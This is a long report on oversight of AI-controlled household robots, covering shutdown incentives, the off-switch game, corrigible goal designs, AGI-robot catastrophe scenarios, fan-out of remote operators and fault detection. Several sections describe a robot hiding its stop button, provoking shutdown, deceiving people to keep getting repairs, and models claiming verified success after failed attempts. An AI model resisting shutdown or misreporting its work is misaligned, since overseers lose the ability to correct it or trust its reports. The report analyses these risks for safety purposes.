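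Carrying out assigned work doesn't exempt today's robots from the argument, because its premises don't depend on who set the goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) opposes AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, partly because a system that changed its assigned goal might adopt one that endangers humanity. A ban on self-directed goals would prevent that, but would still allow a robot to pursue an assigned goal too single-mindedly. Limited planning ability is a better reason to think today's robots are easy to stop than the fact that people assign their goals.

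### From a useful means to an actual plan

Soares and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can easily make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. The problem starts when an agent, unlike a robot vacuum, can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people who might press it, or building other agents that have no button.

Even a planner that could consider them might not choose them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that survival or power would be useful to an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent will pursue them, let alone that it would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The breakfast robot could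 likewise give weight to the son's instructions and his mother's safety as well as to breakfast.

The best-known attempt to give the argument a mathematical basis is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. In a simplified case, a robot can end up in any of four permanent states, one of which is being off. If four different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible way, being off has the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments, so the robot does better by staying on in most of them. The theorem extends this to robots that can move between states, and shows that actions which keep more options open tend to be best.

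Thorstad replies that a real robot pursues the goal it has, and that its behaviour under shuffled goals is weak evidence of what it will do. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method implies that most robots would go there, which would give designers an easy substitute for an off switch. But if a sensible robot would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

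This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about its behaviour is limited evidence of what it would do when controlling a machine.

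*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It treats an agent with unknown goals as if its goals had been drawn at random, and defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. On some versions of this definition, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But many positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first option, while an agent that likes only one will choose the second, so predicting the choice requires knowing the agent's goals.

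Tarsney thinks the prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The prediction may be relatively uninformative when no agent can get close to such power and seeking it is risky, as is plainly the case for a household robot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence that AI systems can undermine human control, but says current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control.

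### What a body adds

A robot can avoid interruption in ways that a chatbot can't, such as standing with its stop button against a wall, holding a door shut or walking away. But having a body also makes it depend on people to supply its electricity, replace its grippers and repair its motors. A robot with a four-hour battery, like that of Figure's humanoids, might run out of power within hours of evading its owner.

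This dependence is a safeguard today, but it has limits. A robot that can reach its own charging dock doesn't need anyone to plug it in, and a four-hour charge lasts long enough for it to hurt someone. A capable planner that needs repairs also has a reason to keep people willing to help, which it could do by deceiving them as well as by obeying them. And if the model that directs the robot runs on a distant server, it can keep running after a flat battery has stopped the robot's arms.

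### Writing a duty to stop into the goal

An obvious remedy is to make stopping part of the robot's goal, for example by rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues showed that the size of this reward is hard to get right. Suppose a morning's undisturbed work is worth 10 to the robot, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. The robot could hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or misbehave to provoke a press, which raises it to 90%. Either action takes effort and reduces the value of undisturbed work to 9.

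| Reward for shutting down when told | Work normally | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the robot gets no reward for being switched off, it does best by hiding the off button. If the reward is 20, it does best by behaving badly enough that someone switches it off. When the reward equals the value of the work, the robot does best by working normally, but it is still indifferent to the button and has no reason to repair it if the button breaks.

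Soares and colleagues also consider it inadequate to add penalties for hiding the shutdown button or deceiving people. They expect a clever agent to look for methods the penalties don't cover, and they compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Later proposals change the structure of the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to people first, then keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and finally a bounded reward for the task. Under this ranking, no number of breakfasts could justify disobeying an order to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have preferences only between histories of the same length. A robot trained this way would prefer a good breakfast to a burnt one but have no preference between ten years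 of service and one month, so it would have no reason to prolong its own operation.

These designs show that an agent can have a persistent goal and still be willing to stop, which Omohundro's original claim allowed for. They don't yet show that developers can reliably train a large model to have such preferences. Cullen and colleagues worked with agents in small grid worlds, where each move is one step left, right, up or down.

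### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the robot unsure whether its plan is a good one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to intervene, or propose its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

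Suppose the breakfast robot plans to throw out some unlabelled jars from the fridge. The plan is worth +10 to the resident if the jars hold spoiled food and −20 if they hold something she needs. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that they hold spoiled food.

- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring to her** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if she knows what is in the jars. She allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

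Deferring is worth 6 more than the next best choice. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn no more from the press than from a power cut, and it would gain nothing by waiting.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table below assumes that the resident may make mistakes and that she is equally likely to misjudge good and bad plans.

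| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who is always right | Advantage of deferring | Error rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error |

If the resident is wrong 10% of the time, the robot that is 60% confident still gains 4.6 by deferring. The robot that is 99% confident would do better to act without asking. A robot that is certain the jars are spoiled loses nothing by deferring to someone who is always right, but it does worse by deferring if there is even a small chance of a mistaken veto.

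When a robot no longer benefits from deferring to a person, its next step depends on how confident it is that its plan is good. If the person is very unreliable, a robot with 60% confidence would switch itself off, because acting has a negative expected value. At 90% confidence, it would act without deferring to the person. Acting without deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

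A robot can also be too uncertain. If it is far less sure of people's wishes than its evidence warrants, it will keep asking about things it could have settled itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar tradeoff between being too certain to defer and too uncertain to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people sometimes err, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

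The game covers a single decision, but a robot in a standing role makes thousands. As the robot learned the household's habits, its confidence would tend to rise, moving it towards the lower rows of the table, where deferring brings little benefit. This is harmless if the robot has learned what the resident wants, since it then needs less correction, but dangerous if its confidence grows faster than its accuracy. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Carey in which a robot with mistaken initial beliefs about the person's values or rationality can still resist correction.

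Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that if the robot could find out some other way, it might disable the switch, learn the answer and then decide for itself. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. They find that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, a resident in her bedroom might order the robot to stop without knowing that it was putting out a fire in the kitchen. Letting the two communicate never lowers the value they can expect to achieve together, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

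Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper problem that a robot can be unsure how to achieve its goal and still be fixed on the wrong one. They imagine a system that is built to maximize people's internal satisfaction and experiments to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It doesn't know the answer, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's goal is the person's own good, which is what designers find hardest to specify.

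### Advanced AI with robot bodies

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, is the most detailed analysis of robots as a route to catastrophe. It considers what could happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, controlled large numbers of mobile, dexterous robots. Most of its scenarios begin with hijacking. A criminal might use a home robot to assault its owner, or a hostile state might take over robots, drones and driverless vehicles to attack a major port. The report also considers a misaligned AGI coordinating such an attack itself. If many robots shared one vulnerability, a single software update could turn them all into weapons.

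By their account, several parts of this scenario were missing in September 2025. AGI did not exist, and experts disagreed about when it might. Models trained to control many kinds of robot still had practical problems. General models have since begun to control real robot arms, but they are slow and often fail at simple jobs such as folding a cloth.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating one step toward catastrophe as evidence for the whole sequence. To cause a catastrophe, an autonomous system would need some combination of capability, autonomy, access and persistence, and even all four wouldn't guarantee one. Someone predicting human extinction would also have to explain why the harm spread, why attempts to intervene failed, and why the survivors couldn't recover. A home robot with a standing role has persistence and some physical access,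 which may be enough for a serious accident in the home but is far too little to support a forecast of catastrophe.

A robot can cause serious harm without a self-directed goal, or even a persistent one. Perlo and colleagues describe research in which people bypassed the safeguards of commercially available robots, and say attackers could use this to make robots collide with people or detonate explosives. They also imagine a swarm of robots that gets stuck and runs people over while trying to free itself. Adewumi and colleagues focus on systems that set their own objectives, but they think autonomous weapons that merely adapt to their surroundings could threaten humanity's existence without responsible oversight.

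Perlo and colleagues are unsure how AGI would affect these risks, since it might both speed up the deployment of robots and make better safety measures possible. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and favour limits that depend on where a robot works. They suggest giving each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires, and allowing software updates only when it is at rest and plugged in at an authorized station. These measures would limit the damage from a hijacked robot as well as from one that resisted correction. They also suggest banning AGI from robot controllers and using narrower AI instead. Applying that ban to the general models now available would rule out the breakfast robot's top layer, which lets the robot handle requests that nobody programmed.

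## Human oversight of long physical tasks

Human oversight means that a person can find out what a robot is doing and change or stop it in time to make a difference. Even if the robot accepts correction, the overseer needs information about it and its surroundings, enough understanding to recognize a mistake, and time to respond before harm happens. The overseer also needs the authority to overrule the robot and a working means of doing so, such as a stop button within reach.

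Oversight can fail if any one of these five conditions is missing. Suppose a visiting nurse sees the breakfast robot carrying boiling water too close to the resident's arm. She has a few seconds to act, but if the only stop control is an app on the son's phone, she can only shout or pull the resident away.

### Four ways to oversee a robot

A person can oversee a robot by approving each step in advance, watching and intervening if something goes wrong, helping remotely when the robot requests it, or reviewing its work afterwards. Longer tasks make each of these methods harder in a different way.

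| Form of oversight | Conditions that longer tasks strain most |
|---|---|
| Approving each step | Time, because requests pile up, and then understanding, because people stop reading them |
| Watching, with power to intervene | Information, because attention drifts away from a robot that rarely fails |
| Remote assistance on request | Information, because the helper joins partway through and sees only what the robot sends, and time, if several robots ask at once |
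| Review afterwards | Means to act, because any harm is already done, and information, because there is more to review than anyone can watch |

Having a person approve each step suits short tasks better than long ones. If a home robot makes 60 decisions while preparing breakfast and the resident spends five seconds approving each, she is interrupted 60 times and spends five minutes on approvals. Over a month, she would give 1,800 approvals, nearly all for harmless actions such as picking up a spoon. She could instead approve the whole plan at the start, but no one would know yet what the kitchen would look like when the robot reached each step.

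Reviewing recordings takes less effort but misses a lot. Suppose the robot leaves a pan handle sticking over the edge of the hob on 5% of mornings, and the son watches recordings of three breakfasts a month. He has about a 14% chance of seeing the mistake in a given month. He would do better to watch the mornings when the software recorded something unusual, although this only helps with problems the software can detect.

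Authority can weaken under any of the four arrangements. Over a year, the son may move abroad, a different nurse may take over, and the resident may become too ill to give instructions. A standing role can therefore continue after oversight of it has lapsed, even if the robot still works as it did on the first day.

### How much time a person has

A frontier model can take ten seconds, or even forty, to make a decision. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 to 40 metres. A spoken "stop" therefore has to bypass the model, as a physical stop button should.

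People also take time to respond. If someone watching a robot that moves at 1 metre per second needs two seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the robot travels 2 metres in that time. A remote worker who has to answer a call, open the camera view and understand the situation might need 30 seconds. Remote assistance is therefore safe only if the robot has already stopped, or is doing something harmless, by the time it asks for help.

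Slow models have one advantage for oversight. If the robot stands still while it computes its next step, a person has time to read a planned action such as "turn on the hob" and object. The robot should then check its surroundings again before it moves.

### How many robots one person can cover

A firm that rents out hundreds of robots is unlikely to employ an overseer for each one. Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is roughly how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

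Fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can oversee, is NT ÷ IT + 1, where NT is how long a robot works alone and IT is how long each intervention takes. NT ÷ IT is the number of other robots the operator can help while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot. Habilis-β, the box-packing model, ran for about 137 seconds between interventions. If each intervention took 30 seconds, fan-out would be 137 ÷ 30 + 1 ≈ 5.6, so one person could cover at most five robots.

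Reaching five would require the robots to ask for help one at a time, at convenient intervals. The figures in the table below come from a standard queueing model in which requests instead arrive at random and each takes a random amount of time, 30 seconds on average.

| Robots per person | Share of time the person is busy | Requests that arrive while she is busy | Average wait before she starts |
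|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 18% | 5 s |
| 3 | 50% | 35% | 12 s |
| 4 | 64% | 50% | 21 s |
| 5 | 75% | 64% | 33 s |

With five robots, the average wait for the operator is longer than the intervention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting time to interaction time in the formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. A 33-second wait reduces fan-out from 5.6 to 3.2. The paper also cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The person with five robots exceeds that limit.

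Robots also wait when nobody has noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. When they included waiting time, the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The prediction fell by 36% even when the drones were so automated that operators only had to deal with exceptions.

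*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a more optimistic result. In its mathematical analysis and simulations of robots surveying an area, one person could always manage a team at least as large as fan-out. The two results are compatible if they count different things. An extra survey robot can increase the total area covered even if it sometimes has to wait. For household work, the lower figures are the better guide because a robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil is a hazard. Researchers are still revising the formula, and Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a version in *Fan-Out Revisited* that they say is more accurate than earlier ones.

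Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Goodrich note that users who distrust a robot step in sooner. In their experiments, users often saw that a robot was heading into a dead end before the robot detected any problem. Someone who only answers the robot's requests would miss such mistakes, which is an argument for having a person watch it.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are bad at watching for rare events. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses operators of automated industrial plants and aircraft, and cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

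Bainbridge also pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator then gets little practice and has to take over when conditions are unusual and the work is hardest. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they almost never get to practise on a real fault.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under the control of its automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road, even though a safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

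Smart Cities Dive reported that the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before. In between, the software kept changing its classification of her, and it never predicted that she would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk. At about 40 miles an hour, a car travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. An attentive driver might have had time to brake, but one relying on the car for a warning would not.

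Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, so exhaustion from a long shift does not explain her inattention. She had the authority to brake and a working pedal, but she wasn't taking in the information she needed to know when to brake.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. They also criticized Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The division running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking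 more than four seconds before the impact.

One crash can't show how often monitoring fails, but Bainbridge's argument and the investigation suggest that telling someone to pay attention isn't an adequate safeguard. A rental firm shouldn't rely on an 80-year-old user to monitor its robot for safety, especially after the robot has made breakfast without trouble for three months.

### Remote staff behind robotaxis

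Robotaxi companies mostly use remote assistance on request, and their fleets provide the best evidence of how it works at scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer requests from the driving system rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the system can use or reject their advice.

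This ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds, agents working without a pause could have answered one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The staffing figures are consistent with that rate, but the true rate may be far lower.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven US companies how often remote staff intervene, and all seven declined to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). May Mobility argued in its letter to the senator that such figures could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. Defining a standard measure would address that problem, and the lack of one is a poor reason to publish nothing.

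The two companies also give their staff different powers. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, although Waymo says they have done so only in training.

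A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many Waymo cars to ask for human help at once. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion, and the company temporarily suspended its service in the area.

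The queueing table above assumes that robots need help independently of one another, so it would have been far too optimistic that day. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. In Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

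Waymo's main technical response was to give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks that the company introduced as a precaution. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake, which Waymo didn't say.

Remote assistants can also be wrong. A federal investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have contributed, but gives no evidence. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for staff abroad. Such delays matter a lot when steering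 a car remotely, but much less when advising a stopped car, because the assistant needs several seconds to understand the scene anyway.

The safest arrangements allow for the possibility that nobody answers. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that if a remote specialist doesn't respond to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks, and the company records every session. A home robot would need a similar fallback for times when the son is in a meeting and doesn't see its question.

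### Meaningful human control

An overseer can have a stop button and still have little influence over what a robot does. In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for real control. They wrote largely about autonomous weapons but intended the conditions to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

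Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. The breakfast manager can satisfy tracking while the son is at work, as long as it changes what it does when there is good reason to. If the resident develops a nut allergy, it should stop serving muesli with hazelnuts. If she is asleep after a bad night, it should leave the coffee grinder alone. A robot that kept to the son's original menu in both cases would follow his instructions but fail the tracking condition.

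Tracking is harder to assess when people's reasons conflict, as when the son wants his mother to eat less sugar and she wants jam. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account depends on which reasons are relevant, and people in a shared home often disagree about that. The contract could settle some of these disputes in advance, for example by letting the resident decide what she eats.

Tracing is harder to satisfy when the robot has a standing role. When the robot arrives, the son may have read the manual and watched it work for a week. Eight months later, it has had several software updates and learned new behaviors, and he may no longer know what it would do if the smoke alarm went off. The maker's engineers understand the software but have never met his mother. If nobody has kept up an understanding of both the robot and his mother, the arrangement no longer satisfies tracing, even though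 the stop button still works.

The conditions don't include a test that an inspector could apply, and people could disagree about how much understanding is enough. They are most useful for identifying oversight that exists in name only. A remote worker who oversees robots in forty homes and clicks "approve" on every request has formal authority over each robot, but her approvals don't make the robots more responsive to anyone's reasons.

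### Terms for a standing role

A person who hands over a role can't foresee every decision it will involve, so she has to set limits beforehand. The examples below are for the breakfast manager.

| Term | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Prepare and clear away breakfast in this flat, between 7 and 10 a.m. | Software that blocks other tasks |
| Spending | €40 a week, at one grocer | The payment account |
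| Force and speed | Fixed maximums, lower when a person is within reach | The body controller |
| Expiry | Three months, unless the son renews it | A date that the robot's own software can't change |
| Revocation | The son can end the role at any time, and anyone present can stop the robot | A remote command and a physical button |
| Referral back | Changes to the resident's diet, using the hob while she is asleep, entering her bedroom | A block on each action until the son or the resident agrees |

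The limits have to hold even when someone asks the robot to exceed them. In Ferreira's theory of delegated agents, an instruction operates within the mandate and can't widen it, however clearly the principal expresses it. If the son says "order more coffee" when the week's money has run out, the robot shouldn't treat the request as permission to overspend. He can raise the limit only by amending the mandate. Ferreira also wants non-learning parts of the system to enforce the limits, so that the robot can't gradually loosen them with experience.

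There is good evidence against relying on the foundation model to refuse dangerous requests. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites tests in which six models refused 72% of requests made as text but only 18% when they were controlling a real robot's hand. This is another reason to keep the limits on force and speed outside the model.

Spending limits need to cover a period as well as a single purchase. A robot limited to €10 per purchase could still spend €300 in a month by making one purchase a day. An expiry date also forces the son to review what the robot has been doing and decide whether to renew its role, which helps with the tracing condition.

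Revoking a robot's role in the middle of a task can leave a physical hazard, such as oil heating on the hob. The robot's mandate should still allow it to do whatever is needed to reach a safe state, such as turning off the heat and putting the pan down, but nothing more. An emergency stop is different, because the person pressing it may need the robot's arm to stop moving immediately.

The list of matters that a robot must refer back to a person should be fixed in advance. The off-switch game suggests that a robot that judged for itself when to ask might stop asking just when it was confidently wrong. But too long a list would bring back the 1,800 approvals a month. Ferreira gives a good example of which matters to refer back. An assistant overhears its principal promise a colleague a report by Friday. It sets aside time in the principal's calendar and drafts an outline, but leaves him to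 send the report and waits for a break in the conversation before asking him to confirm. The breakfast manager could likewise draft a new shopping list after a doctor's visit and wait for the son to approve it before buying anything.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

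Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but neither sets a response time or a maximum number of machines per person. They also place no duty on people who use AI for private purposes, so the son would not have to train as an overseer, though the rental firm might have to train its staff.

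The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They also agreed that machinery would no longer come directly under Article 14. The European Commission would instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation.

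The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own supervision rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse vehicles. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warn of present or impending danger. The supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine, or to move it to a safe position and condition. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

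These rules are more concrete than Article 14, and they would prevent a warehouse from running its vehicles after the supervisor's connection failed. But they don't limit how many machines one supervisor may cover. If forty vehicles got lost at once, each could have an active supervisory function and still wait a long time for help.

It is less clear what these rules require of home robots. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances already covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether a humanoid that makes breakfast is a household appliance. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules created confusing requirements. The 2026 agreement would reduce that overlap, but a robot that counted as a household appliance would still fall outside the supervision rules for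 mobile machinery, even if it did the same work as a robot in a hotel kitchen.

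## Recovering from faults without a person at hand

A robot with a standing role will sometimes fail when nobody can help. For example, the son may be in a meeting, his mother back in bed, and the remote staff busy with other robots. The robot then has to deal with the fault itself, or at least keep it from getting worse until someone is free.

### Why long tasks depend on recovery

Small failure rates compound over a long task. Suppose making breakfast takes 200 steps, the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single unrepaired failure ruins the meal. Without repairs, the chance of success is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the robot catches and repairs nine in ten of its failures, only one step in a thousand has an unrepaired failure, and the chance rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%.

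More generally, if each step succeeds with probability p and the robot repairs a share r of its failures, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n.

Repairing nine in ten failures therefore helps as much as making every step ten times as reliable.

Current robots repair far fewer than that. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-6 Astra's individual actions as it controlled robots on 12 manipulation benchmarks. Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions, and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. The table applies the 57.7% figure to the 200-step breakfast.

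| Share of failures repaired | Chance of a complete breakfast |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| 57.7% | 43% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

The formula assumes that failures are independent and that a repair leaves everything as good as before, which real repairs may not do. Astra succeeded in 75.1% of episodes with no failed action and 40.3% of those with one or two, although part of that gap may arise because harder tasks produce more failures. Almost half of its successful episodes included at least one failed action, so Astra would have done much worse if it couldn't recover. Du and colleagues used Astra itself to label the actions, but found that its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400.

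### The order of recovery

Suppose the breakfast robot is holding a pan of hot porridge in one hand and lifting a jam jar with the other. The jar slips and breaks near the resident's feet. A full recovery has seven steps.

| Step | Who or what decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | The event monitor, or a model checking the camera images | It misses the fault, or raises a false alarm |
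| Contain it | The event monitor and body controller, under rules set beforehand | The robot stops too late, or drops the pan |
| Reach a safe state | Software following a plan that the maker wrote | The plan doesn't suit this kitchen or this fault |
| Diagnose the cause | The foundation model, or a remote technician | It blames the wrong cause |
| Repair or retry | The foundation model, within the robot's mandate | It repeats the mistake or does new damage |
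| Verify the result | A checker, preferably separate from the model that did the work | It accepts a failure as a success |
| Decide whether to resume | The robot, a person in the room or the operator, depending on the fault | The robot moves while someone is still in danger |

In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a robot reaches a safe state before it retries anything. If a robot drops a jar of jam while holding porridge, it should put the porridge down before it works out why the jar slipped. It can't restore the jar, so recovery may mean giving up on the jam, warning the resident about the broken glass and calling someone to sweep it up.

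### Detecting the fault

A sensor in a robot's hand may detect a falling jar at once. Other failures, such as a lid that looks closed but isn't, show only in the result, and robots increasingly rely on vision-language models to detect them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored them on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

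The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. Detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 60% on assembly tasks of that kind.

A score of 77% is less useful than it sounds when failures are rare. Suppose a detector labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and checks all 200 steps of making breakfast, of which two fail on average. It would catch about 1.5 of the two failures and raise false alarms on about 46 of the 198 good steps, a rate of 23%. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a calculation that, even with an otherwise ideal detector, unnecessary resets outweigh the savings from stopping failures early once the false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold of 2.0% to 3.3%.

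Navasardyan and colleagues also found a bias towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model Gemma-4-31B-it described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. The model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so more reasoning would not obviously help.

The evidence for this bias comes mostly from reading one model's reasoning on a small share of its errors. Two of the specialized detectors erred the other way and labelled nearly everything a failure. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But failures made up 79.7% of the attempts in its original test, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well.

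Newer models have the same trouble in at least some tasks. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated robot tasks with hidden traps. On two tasks where failure was hard to see, the models claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. One of the two tasks was to put cubes into a box with a transparent lid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 detected that the arm had stopped descending too early, but mistook the lid for the floor of the box, released the cube and reported that it had verified the result. In 69% of the false claims by Opus and Astra, the model had detected something odd and explained it away, which better cameras alone wouldn't fix.

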